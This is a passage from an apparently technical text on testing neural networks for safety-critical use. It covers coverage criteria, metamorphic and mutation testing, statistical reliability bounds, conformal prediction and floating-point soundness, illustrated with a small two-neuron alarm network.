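The helicopter project's checks on its weight file would not detect this wrong weight either. At power-on, the device verifies a checksum, which detects any change made after the engineers computed it, but this weight was already wrong by then. The limit on the size of the weights does not depend on their signs.

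But the function is different. For x1 = 0.8 and x2 = −0.8, the original network outputs 1.6 and the alarm sounds, while the new one outputs 0 and the alarm stays silent. This breaks the property that the alarm always sounds when x1 is above 0.5. A verifier would find this counterexample if someone had written the property down, and a tester would find it by running the code on that input if they knew the alarm should sound.

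## Running tests: choosing inputs, judging outputs, measuring coverage

One run at (0.8, −0.8) exposes the wrong weight if the tester picks that input and knows the alarm should sound. Neither is easy with a real network. Testers of ordinary critical software use coverage to help choose inputs. They measure which parts of the code their tests have executed and write more tests for the rest.

Code coverage is almost useless for a network. In the C function from the previous section, the input (−0.4, 0.6) switches one hidden neuron on and leaves the other off, so this one test executes every line and takes both sides of the only branch that depends on the input.

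### Counting neurons instead of lines

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which treats neurons rather like lines of code. A neuron counts as covered if at least one test pushes its output above a threshold t:

neuron coverage = number of covered neurons / number of neurons

With t = 0, the single input (1, 0) covers the whole example network, because both hidden neurons output 1. But this test would not detect the wrong weight from the previous section. That weight multiplies x2, which is 0 here, so the correct and faulty networks both output 2.

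On larger networks, coverage depends heavily on the threshold. In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues gave sets of 5,000 texts to the language model Llama-2 and measured average coverage of 96.6% with a threshold of 0.25, but only 37.1% with a threshold of 0.75. Results also vary between networks. In *DeepXplore*, 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks, whereas *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs covered nearly all neurons.

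Researchers responded with finer criteria. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) collects their formulas. For k-multisection coverage, the tester records each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data, divides that range into k equal sections, and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. Boundary coverage counts the neurons that the tests push outside that range. Top-k coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test input.

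These are harder to satisfy, but a weak set of tests can still satisfy them. Suppose that both hidden neurons in the example ranged from 0 to 2 on the training data, and k is 5. The input (1, 0) now reaches only two of the ten sections. Five inputs reach all ten: (0.95, 0.85), (0.95, 0.35), (1, 0), (0.95, −0.35) and (0.95, −0.85). The alarm sounds for all five, so this suite has full coverage without checking that the alarm can stay silent.

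Aviation's strictest coverage criterion for ordinary code, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the decision "(a or b) and c", two tests show this for a if b is false and c is true in both, and a is true in only one. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapts this idea to pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Two tests cover a pair if the first neuron switches between on and off, no other neuron in its layer does, and the second neuron switches too. Three variants replace one or both switches with a change in value that the tester considers large enough.

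If we treat the alarm as the second neuron in each pair, three tests cover both pairs in the example. The first, (−0.5, 0), leaves both hidden neurons off and the alarm silent. The second, (0.4, 0.9), turns on only h1, and the third, (0.4, −0.9), turns on only h2. The alarm sounds in both cases. This suite is much better than the previous one, and its third test would give a different result if the weight were wrong. But the number of pairs grows quickly with network size, and an ACAS Xu network has 12,500 between its hidden layers alone.

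### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that structural coverage criteria are more likely than others to be adopted for certification, because they resemble established criteria. Adopting them would be justified only if test suites with higher coverage also found more faults.

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested this on six image classifiers and two networks that steer a car. They generated their tests with two standard attacks, algorithms that look for small changes to an input that make the network's answer wrong. To raise coverage deliberately, they added a term to each attack that rewards spreading activity over more neurons. This produced 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images. They then compared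 neuron coverage with three qualities of a good suite, in 64 settings each:

| Quality of the suite | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Natural-looking images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even spread over the possible outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Raising neuron coverage usually made the tests worse, or at least no better. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against making it the goal when generating tests, though they don't call it useless.

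Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020) showed in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* that adding inputs of any kind to a test set can raise its coverage. Earlier evidence for coverage as a measure was therefore flawed, because it relied on the rise seen when researchers added inputs produced by adversarial attacks. In the 2020 trial, 5,000 photographs reached a k-multisection coverage of 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised it to 63.83%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary photographs instead raised it to 64.50%.

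They then compared equal-sized test sets, 500 at a time, for nine combinations of network and data. The neuron criteria generally had at most a weak positive correlation with the share of inputs that caused errors. A measure of how unusual each input's activations are relative to the training data did better on more than half of the combinations, but its performance was unstable.

In the newest study, Ren, Song and colleagues started with 5,000 texts that a language model classified correctly. They made two altered copies of each, one that changed the model's answer and one with similar changes that did not. Both sets of copies raised coverage, and the copies that caused errors raised it by only 0.32% more on average. In some cases the harmless changes raised it more. Language models are very different from the small networks in embedded devices, but Chen and colleagues found the same pattern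 in images.

Coverage reflected the variety of a test set. In 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks, a set of varied texts had higher coverage than sets made by slightly altering a few texts.

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), who give the main reply in support of coverage, accept much of this criticism. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, they argue that the mistake was treating each neuron as a separate unit, like a line of code, when neurons in a layer work together. Their criterion, NLC, measures how widely the outputs of a layer's neurons vary and how they vary together. They report that NLC tracks a test set's diversity and its ability to reveal errors, and that a test generator guided by it finds more varied errors in more natural images.

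Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although no test was removed. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring tests that lower the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times, the lowest NLC value was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed over 89% of the total, so the other layers have little effect on NLC. They don't dispute the use of NLC for guiding a test generator.

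Kim and colleagues also argue that it is unfair to expect coverage to predict the number of failures exactly, because a suite of rare and difficult cases may find many faults while covering little of the network's normal behaviour. Coverage doesn't predict failures exactly for ordinary code either. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) finds correlations below 0.5 between coverage and the detection of real bugs, without accounting for suite size.

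A developer who sees an unexecuted line of code can read it and write a test for it, but can't do the same for an uncovered neuron, because nobody knows which situation it stands for. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that high neuron coverage may only mean that the test set has the same biases as the training set. If neither contains a pedestrian in a wheelchair, the tests can activate every neuron and still miss that case. Low coverage is a reason to look for more varied inputs, but high coverage is poor evidence of safety. Researchers still report coverage, for example in *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026).

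### Judging an output without knowing the right answer

A test also needs an oracle, a way to decide whether the output is correct. For `t = d / v`, a calculator is enough, but a pedestrian detector has no specification from which to work out the answer. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) weighted the testing methods in ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, by how strongly the standard recommends each one. They estimated that only 52% of the methods by weight are still usable without a specification.

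The usual oracle is a person who labels each test image. This is slow, and it works only for images that somebody has already collected. *DeepXplore* instead runs several networks trained for the same task and looks for inputs on which they disagree. At least one network must then be wrong, although a person still has to decide which. The method misses any error that all the networks share, and networks trained on similar data are likely to share errors.

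Metamorphic testing avoids the need for a correct answer by checking a relation between two outputs of the same network. Suppose that a network steers a car from camera images and turns the wheel 10 degrees to the left for a picture of a bend. The tester adds artificial fog to the picture and runs the network again. Nobody has to know the ideal angle for this bend, because the road has not moved and the two angles should be nearly equal:

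|f(picture with fog) − f(picture)| ≤ δ

If the second answer is 2 degrees to the right, the test fails. Harel-Canada and colleagues describe DeepTest, which applies such relations to steering networks and alters the images with geometric and other transformations. DeepRoad uses a generative model to change the weather in a road scene, for example to rain or snow.

The formula resembles local robustness, but a test can use fog that changes every pixel by far more than a verifier could handle. However, each test covers only one picture and one version of the fog. An engineer also has to choose δ and decide which changes should not affect the answer. For example, fog thick enough to hide the bend would be an unfair test.

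A metamorphic test can find the wrong weight in the two-neuron network. Suppose x2 is an obstacle's offset to the left or right, and the engineer knows the side should make no difference. The outputs for (0.8, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.8) should then be equal. The original network outputs 1.6 for both inputs. The faulty one outputs 3.2 and 0, so the test exposes the fault even though nobody has specified when the alarm should sound.

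The relation cannot detect errors that affect both outputs in the same way. If the alarm should sound only when x1 is above 0.5, as we assumed when discussing rule extraction, the original network gives false alarms at both (0.4, 0.9) and (0.4, −0.9). The network still passes the test because its outputs at these two points are equal.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing measures the quality of a test suite by planting faults on purpose. Each altered version of the program is a mutant, and a test "kills" a mutant if it reveals the difference from the original. Kao, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *ADEPT*, a tool that brings together many measures of test quality, give the standard score:

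mutation score = killed mutants / all mutants

We can make six mutants of the example network by reversing the sign of a different weight in each. The input (1, 0) kills four of them because the alarm no longer sounds. It misses the two mutants with a changed weight on x2, one of which contains the fault from the previous section. The mutation score is therefore 67%, although neuron coverage is 100%. The score is more useful than the coverage figure because the surviving mutants show that we need a test in which x2 is not zero.

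The result depends on which faults the tester plants. The five inputs that reached full k-multisection coverage kill all six mutants. But a seventh mutant that adds 1 to the output survives, because the alarm still sounds for all five inputs. The input (−0.4, 0.6) kills it, because the output rises from 0.2 to 1.2 and the alarm sounds when it should not.

Real tools make mutants in two ways. Model-level mutation changes the trained network directly, as in this example. Source-level mutation introduces a fault before training, for instance in the training program, and then trains a network with it. Source-level faults are closer to the mistakes developers make, but each mutant requires its own training run. The resulting networks must also be compared carefully, since two runs of a correct training program can produce networks that disagree on some inputs.

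Kim and colleagues used 101 source-level mutants to compare two test sets of small photographs. The ordinary set killed 44 mutants. The other set, whose photographs had been altered by attacks but not enough to change the network's answers, killed 46. Kim and colleagues conclude that such altered images are useful tests because they lie close to the boundary between two answers. Perhaps more strikingly, each set missed over half of the mutants, although some of these may behave almost the same as the original network.

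A high mutation score shows that the tests would detect certain changes to a network, but not that the original network is correct, because the score uses the original's outputs as the reference.

### Looking for failures with attacks and fuzzing

Most inputs drawn at random from a test set give correct answers, so testers also search for failures directly. The simplest gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. It works out how a small change in each input would affect the training loss, and moves every input by ε in the direction that increases it:

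x_new = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

An attack has to lower y to silence the alarm at (0.8, 0.3). Both hidden neurons are on, so y = 2·x1, and the attack reduces x1 by ε and leaves x2 unchanged. With ε = 0.3 it reaches (0.5, 0.3), where the alarm is silent. We already know that no smaller change would have worked.

The same attack fails at (−0.5, 0) because both neurons are off, so small input changes don't affect y and the gradient is zero. Yet adding 0.8 to each input gives (0.3, 0.8), where y = 1.1 and the alarm sounds. A stronger attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random nearby point and takes many small steps, so it has a chance of leaving such flat regions.

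Fuzzing needs no gradients. A coverage-guided fuzzer for an image network works roughly like this:

1. Take an image with a known label from a queue.
2. Alter it at random, for instance by rotating it, blurring it or changing some pixels, but not so much that the label would change.
3. Run the network. If the answer no longer matches the label, record a failure.
4. If the altered image increases coverage, add it to the queue as a starting point for further changes.

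Step 4 comes from fuzzers for ordinary software, where reaching new code often leads to new bugs. Its benefit for neural networks is doubtful. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that the failures credited to high coverage more likely come from the search for adversarial inputs. Ren, Song and colleagues found that using coverage to guide the search increased the number of adversarial texts only slightly (their paper gives both 3.35% and 4.56%).

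Yang and colleagues compared a coverage-guided fuzzer, DeepHunter, with the two gradient attacks on nine networks. The attacks found more failures, but the fuzzer, which can also rotate and blur images, found different ones, so a tester has reason to use both. The tester also has to check that the altered images could occur in service, because a misread traffic sign matters little if no camera could produce the image.

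### Searching in a simulator

A wrong answer for one image may not matter if the next image corrects it, but a run of small errors may cause a crash. Testers run the whole vehicle in a simulator to find such failures. The simulator also makes the oracle simpler, because it tracks the position of every object and can report a collision without anyone labelling an image.

*Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) describes one such framework, Sim-ATAV. It begins with covering arrays, which are lists of scenes that include every combination of values for any small group of settings. Suppose a scene has five settings, such as the weather, the colour of the car ahead and the pedestrian's clothing, and each has four possible values. There are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible scenes, but 16 well-chosen ones include every pair of values from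 different settings. If a failure needs only two of these values, such as dark clothing and rain, one of the 16 scenes will contain both, although the failure may also depend on speeds and distances.

A search program can then adjust the quantities that vary continuously, using a score for how close each run came to failure, such as the smallest distance between the car and the pedestrian. The program changes the pedestrian's starting time or the car's speed, keeps changes that reduce this distance, and stops when it reaches zero. This finds rare failures in far fewer runs than random driving. Because the search concentrates on runs near failure, the share of runs that fail is not an estimate of how often the car would fail on the road.

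The network does not cause every simulated collision. In the braking study by Akinwande and colleagues described earlier, even full braking would probably not have prevented most of the collisions. A tester can rerun each scene with an ideal driver and exclude those in which that driver also collides.

A simulated failure may also result from badly drawn images or an inaccurate model of the brakes. To find out, engineers have to stage the scene on a test track, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian, and see whether the vehicle fails there too. They should also repeat some of the scenes that the vehicle passed in simulation, because an inaccurate simulator can hide failures.

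### When a test fails

If `t = d / v` crashes at v = 0, a programmer can find the line, add a guard and explain why the repair works. A network's failure on a test can rarely be traced to one faulty weight. Sometimes the cause is a bug in the training program. Kim and colleagues note that developers count such bugs, along with badly chosen training settings, among a network's faults. The label may also be wrong. If neither the training program nor the label is the cause, developers can narrow the operational design domain, add a safeguard outside the network, or retrain the network with the failing input and similar ones added to the training examples.

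Retraining can change every weight, including those behind answers that were correct. Suppose again that the alarm should sound only when x1 is above 0.5, and that developers retrain the two-neuron network to remove the false alarm at (0.4, 0.9). Training might reduce the weight from h1 to y from 1 to 0.7:

| Input | Should the alarm sound? | Output before | Output after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
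| (0.4, 0.9) | no | 1.3 | 0.91 | repaired |
| (0.4, −0.9) | no | 1.3 | 1.3 | still a false alarm |
| (0.8, 0.3) | yes | 1.6 | 1.27 | still correct |
| (0.6, 0.3) | yes | 1.2 | 0.93 | new missed alarm |

A developer who reran only the failed test would see it pass, even though the network now misses an alarm it used to give, which may well be the more dangerous error. Developers therefore have to rerun the whole suite after every retraining, along with any proofs that depend on the weights. Inputs close to a boundary between two answers, like (0.6, 0.3), are especially valuable because a small shift in the weights can change their result. Kim and colleagues give this reason for keeping images that an attack has altered without changing the answer.

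Retraining a network on failures found by one method may also leave failures found by another unrepaired. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks on failures found by gradient attacks, this did not repair the failures found by the fuzzer, and vice versa. The study they were replicating had attributed this to the fuzzer's use of rotation and blurring. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting the fuzzer to the kinds of changes that gradient attacks can make, but retraining on the attacks still did not repair the failures the fuzzer found.

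Once developers have used an image for retraining, it is no longer an independent test, because the network may have learned the right answer for that image alone. They can keep it in the suite to detect the return of an old failure, but they need new images of the same situation to find out whether the repair works in general.

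## How many tests would show that failures are rare

If a learned component passes every test in a fresh set, its developers may claim that failures are rare. The number of tests determines how low a failure rate they may claim.

Let p be the probability that the component fails on an input drawn at random from real use. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of passes would take a lot of luck. Testers usually rule out every value of p for which the chance of such a run is below 5%. The largest value left satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives

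p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n, with 95% confidence

The 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded up from 2.996. "95% confidence" means that a component with a higher failure probability would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that this component has a 95% chance of being good enough.

To show that a component fails at most once in 10,000 demands, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 passes in a row. If one test fails and nobody changes the component, the total rises to about 47,000. Running that many tests is feasible for many components. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a British nuclear guideline under which engineers may never assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 for safety-critical software.

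The same formula works for hours of operation. To show that a component fails at most once in a billion hours, it has to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average time to the first failure to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely run more than ten.

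Butler and Finelli also examined reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how the failure rate fell as programmers removed earlier bugs. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement. For the six programs in the experiment, finding just the last bug they had to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

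Another idea is to run several separately written versions of a program and use the majority output. If three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, two of them fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than there would be if the failures were independent. To show that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to measure how often they happen, which takes as long as testing one very reliable program.

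Littlewood and Strigini concluded that better statistics cannot solve the problem, because there is too little evidence to analyse. One solution, in their view, is to design the surrounding system so that it does not need such reliable software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general industrial safety standard, still highly recommends statistical testing at its top level, although the standard notes that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

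This arithmetic doesn't depend on what is inside the component, so it also applies to a neural network. Growth models are even less useful for networks, because they assume that a repair removes one bug and leaves the rest of the program unchanged, whereas retraining can change any answer. Voting has the same weakness as before, because different networks can make the same errors.

A feedforward network keeps no memory of earlier inputs, so a tester can run it as fast as the hardware allows. If the component receives ten inputs per second in service, 3 billion hours correspond to about 10¹⁴ inputs. A computer that processes 10,000 inputs per second would finish in 340 years instead of 340,000. But the tester would still have to collect 10¹⁴ independent inputs and find the right answer for each.

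### Counting miles

Road vehicles have a less demanding benchmark, the human driver. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used the zero-failure formula to work out how far autonomous cars would have to drive to match it. They also considered the more realistic case in which the cars do have accidents, and asked how many miles would show that they are 20% safer than people:

| Event | Rate for human drivers, per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no such event | Miles needed to show a 20% improvement |
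|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

The last column assumes 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion.

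Waymo, a robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, which is about that first distance. Even if nobody had died in a crash on those miles, they would show only that the death rate is probably no higher than that of human drivers.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. This implies about 185 crashes, against a human benchmark of about 1,026. Chance variation for a count that size is around 14% in either direction, so luck cannot explain the difference, though a badly chosen benchmark could explain part of it. An independent study of roughly 50 million miles also found that the cars crashed less often, at 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's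 *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

These figures are for whole vehicles, including any safeguards around their networks. They don't give a failure rate for any single network.

### When the count no longer applies

Strigini, quoted by Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that Kalra and Paddock's argument works "assuming invariance in a system and the way it is used". A component's operational profile describes the way it is used: the situations it meets in service and how often each occurs. An operational design domain lists only the permitted situations, not their frequencies. Tests count towards the formula only if they present situations with the same frequencies as the operational profile.

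The two-neuron network shows what happens otherwise. Suppose again that the alarm should sound exactly when x1 is above 0.5, and that x2 always stays between −0.5 and 0.5 in service. The network is then always right, so a million tests would all pass, and the tester could claim a failure probability below three in a million. If the developers then install the same network, with its weights unchanged, in another vehicle where x2 varies over its full range from −1 to 1, it gives false alarms in the two corners. With inputs spread evenly over the square, it fails on 6.25% of them, or one in 16.

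Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to convert a reliability figure for one environment into one for another. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), so their record is weak evidence of how they would perform on country roads. Averages can also hide differences between cities, as the title of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests.

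The tests must also be independent. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 30,000 in 50 minutes, but 30,000 pictures from one sunny drive are much weaker evidence than 30,000 from different days and places. The calculation also assumes that the test oracle catches every failure. If it misses half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

Finally, the component must stay the same for the test results to apply, as a frozen network does until its next release. The million tests passed by the old network are not evidence about a retrained one. In the earlier example, retraining lowered one weight of the two-neuron network from 1 to 0.7. The old network never failed in the original vehicle, where x2 stays between −0.5 and 0.5, but the new one misses alarms there on 4.4% of evenly spread inputs.

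Littlewood and Strigini make the same point about repairs to ordinary software. A bad repair can make a program worse by any amount, and they see no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. On a strict reading, every new release of a robotaxi's software starts again at zero miles. Waymo has almost certainly changed its software during its 271.3 million miles, so applying the total to the current version assumes that the updates did no harm.

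### Starting from earlier evidence

Developers rarely begin with no knowledge at all, and Bayesian statistics lets them include what they already know. They describe their beliefs about the failure rate before the test as a probability distribution, called the prior, and the test results then update it. For one convenient family of priors, Littlewood and Strigini derive the probability that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failing will survive another t hours:

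((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))^a

The numbers a and b describe the prior. Setting a = 1 and b = 0 represents complete ignorance, and the formula becomes t₀/(t₀ + t). Under this prior, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one.

If a stays at 1, each increase of 1 in b has the same effect as one more hour of failure-free testing. Suppose an engineer wants an even chance that the program will survive a million hours, but can test it for only 1,000. Then b has to be 999,000, so 99.9% of the evidence must come from the prior, and the method doesn't supply that evidence.

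A good record with similar products gives only modest support. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that probability is 92%. Even this figure holds only if the new project resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no accepted measure of similarity for software.

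Rushby's idea of possible perfection could justify a strong prior for ordinary software, but it could hardly justify one for a neural network. A long service record with the previous version is a more natural source for the prior, but a developer who uses it needs separate evidence that the two versions behave alike. The retrained alarm network, for example, went from no failures to a 4.4% failure rate after one weight changed.

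### Testing some situations more than others

Random tests spend most of their time on easy situations. Importance sampling deliberately draws more tests from the dangerous ones, then corrects for this by giving each test a weight:

weight = probability of the situation in real use / probability of the situation in the test

Suppose that one scene in 10,000 contains a pedestrian in the dark, and a network misses one in 100 of these pedestrians but makes no other errors. Its true failure probability is one in a million. A tester who runs 2,000 simulated scenes, half of them with a pedestrian in the dark, will see about ten failures. Each failure has a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2) = 1/5,000, so the estimate is (10 × 1/5,000)/2,000, which is one in a million. Random testing would need about three million passed tests to show that a component fails no more often than that.

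This saving depends on knowing where the failures are. The network passed the other 1,000 scenes, but by the zero-failure formula this shows only that it fails on fewer than about one ordinary scene in 330. If it also misses a rare kind of lorry in daylight, the estimate could be far too low. The tester must also know how often dark scenes occur in real use, because if the true share is one in 1,000, the failure probability is ten times as high. The simulated pedestrians must also look real enough to cause the same errors as real ones.

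A partition of the input space can combine tests with proofs. The tester divides the inputs into regions and adds up the results:

p = (share of use in region 1) × (failure probability in region 1) + the same for every other region

Suppose a verifier proves the answers correct in regions that make up 99% of real use, and 3,000 random tests in the rest all pass. The failure probability in the rest is then at most one in 1,000, so the overall probability is at most one in 100,000. Showing this with random tests alone would require 300,000 passes. The tester again has to know what share of real use falls in each region, and the proof has to show that the answers are correct. This is possible for ACAS Xu because of its table. Proofs of local robustness for a camera-based network don't show correctness, so the regions they cover would still need tests.

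### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a sample of a network's errors into a guarantee about its next answer. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the car ahead:

1. The developers collect 999 labelled images that played no part in training.
2. They measure the network's error on each one and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. They take the 990th error, say 4 metres.
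4. In service, the component reports its estimate plus or minus 4 metres.

If the next image comes from the same source as the other 999, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. The chance that it is no larger than the 990th smallest error is therefore at least 99%. This holds for a network of any size or design, although an inaccurate network gets a wider interval.

The percentage is an average over all images. If one image in ten is taken at night, the intervals can be wrong for a tenth of the night images and still meet the 99% guarantee, provided they are always right by day. Higher percentages also need more data. Developers need at least 9,999 labelled images to guarantee 99.99%, and a guarantee of one error in a billion would again require an impossible number. A change in conditions voids the guarantee, as it does a count of passes.

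Verification tools can use the same idea without labels if the property concerns only the network's output. Kaulen and colleagues describe such a method in NNV, one of the tools in the 2025 competition. The method scales better to larger networks and inputs than the tool's other methods, but its guarantees are only probabilistic.

For the two-neuron network, a simple version would draw 999 random inputs from the square and record the largest output, typically about 1.996. The chance that another random input gives a larger output is then at most one in 1,000. Bound propagation with case splitting proved that no input gives more than 2. That is a much stronger result, but for a very large network, an engineer may only be able to get the sampled one.

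This kind of sampling needs no labels, so it can estimate far smaller probabilities. At 10,000 inputs per second, a computer can test a billion in 28 hours. But the resulting probability applies to inputs drawn at random from the chosen region, and the inputs in operation may be distributed differently. If the outputs are dangerous in only a trillionth of the region, a billion samples will almost certainly miss that part, yet a stuck sensor could keep the component's inputs there for a whole flight.

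## Arithmetic and hardware faults on the device

Most of the proofs described so far concern a mathematical function that adds and multiplies real numbers exactly, but the device runs a program that rounds almost every result. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the implementation gap.

Errors in converting numbers from one format to another have caused accidents in ordinary software. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples, the loss of a $370 million rocket and the deaths of soldiers after an air-defence missile failed.

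### Rounding and the order of additions

Most networks compute with floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. A 64-bit number has one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent and 52 for the digits. A 32-bit number has one, 8 and 23. Since the number of digits is fixed, the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow as the numbers get larger. Above 2⁵³, about nine quadrillion, 64-bit numbers are at least 2 apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 falls exactly halfway between two of them. The usual rule for ties chooses the neighbour whose last bit is 0, which here is 2⁵³. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order:

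(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

In 32-bit arithmetic, the same thing happens at 2²⁴, about 17 million.

A neuron may add up thousands of products, in an order that depends on the software library, the processor and the number of inputs the program handles at once. Graphics processors divide a sum among many units, and the order can change from one run to the next. Some fast convolution methods restructure the whole calculation.

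The two-neuron network needs only three additions, but rounding is enough to break a property that we proved. In exact arithmetic, the alarm sounds whenever x1 is above 0.5. The smallest 32-bit number above 0.5 is 0.5 + 2⁻²⁴, or about 0.50000006. If x1 has this value and x2 is 0.5, the program computes:

1. z1 = x1 + x2. The exact sum is 1 + 2⁻²⁴, halfway between the 32-bit numbers 1 and 1 + 2⁻²³, so z1 becomes 1.
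2. z2 = x1 − x2 = 2⁻²⁴, with no rounding.
3. y = z1 + z2. The exact sum is again 1 + 2⁻²⁴, and y becomes 1.

The exact output is 1 + 2⁻²³, which is above 1, but the program outputs 1, so the alarm doesn't sound. It would sound with 64-bit numbers.

This error is probably harmless, since few sensors are accurate to a ten-millionth. We can also repair the proof by leaving a margin. Rounding in the three additions shifts y by less than a millionth in total. In exact arithmetic, y is above 1.000001 whenever x1 is above 0.5000005, so the program's alarm also sounds for those inputs.

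Manino and colleagues give another example, the activation function SoftSign, which some developers use because it is cheap to compute:

SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|)

The SoftSign function, x / (1 + |x|), never decreases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, however, it maps 15.0 to 0.9375 and the slightly larger 15.00000286 to 0.93749994. The exact denominator for the second input is 16.00000286, but 32-bit numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, so the program rounds it up to 16.00000381. The denominator then grows proportionally more than the numerator, and the quotient falls. A verifier that uses exact real arithmetic could therefore prove that a network of SoftSign neurons is monotonic, while the program could still violate that property for two almost equal inputs.

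### Bounding the ideal output or the deployed one

Verifiers also compute with rounded numbers. To allow for this, some round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the bounds are certain to contain the exact output. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that this makes the proof valid only for the ideal network. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output that the program can produce on its device.

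In the sum above, a verifier that evaluates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right gets 1, which is correct, but a device that adds the 1 before subtracting 2⁵³ outputs 0. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not reveal the device's error, because the exact result is also 1.

Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds hold for the device if the verifier performs the same additions in the same order, with the same precision and rounding. If the device may use any order, a verifier that follows just one can be wrong for some sums. Zonotopes and linear relaxation have the same weakness, because for a plain sum of fixed numbers they do essentially the same calculation as intervals. A verifier could instead look for the orders that give the smallest and largest results, but simple rules such as adding the largest numbers first do not always find them, and the researchers suspect that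 the search is NP-hard.

They then tested eight verifiers, including DeepPoly and two members of the CROWN family, on networks whose behaviour depends on where they run. None was sound for every deployment. They also showed that the ideal and deployed networks can differ by any amount, so a network that is almost always right on one machine may be almost always wrong on another.

The researchers designed their network deliberately, and ordinary training is very unlikely to produce one like it. The result matters most to a manufacturer that buys a trained network from a supplier it does not fully trust. A proof about the ideal network does not rule out behaviour that appears only on the device.

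### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Smaller differences occur without anyone planning them. In the 2025 verification competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another. The inputs were identical, and rounding moved the output across the limit. The organisers had not seen this in earlier years. They scored the results twice, once accepting only counterexamples that broke the property on their own machine, and once also accepting those that missed by up to one millionth. The number of wrong answers in the regular track rose from 62 to 495:

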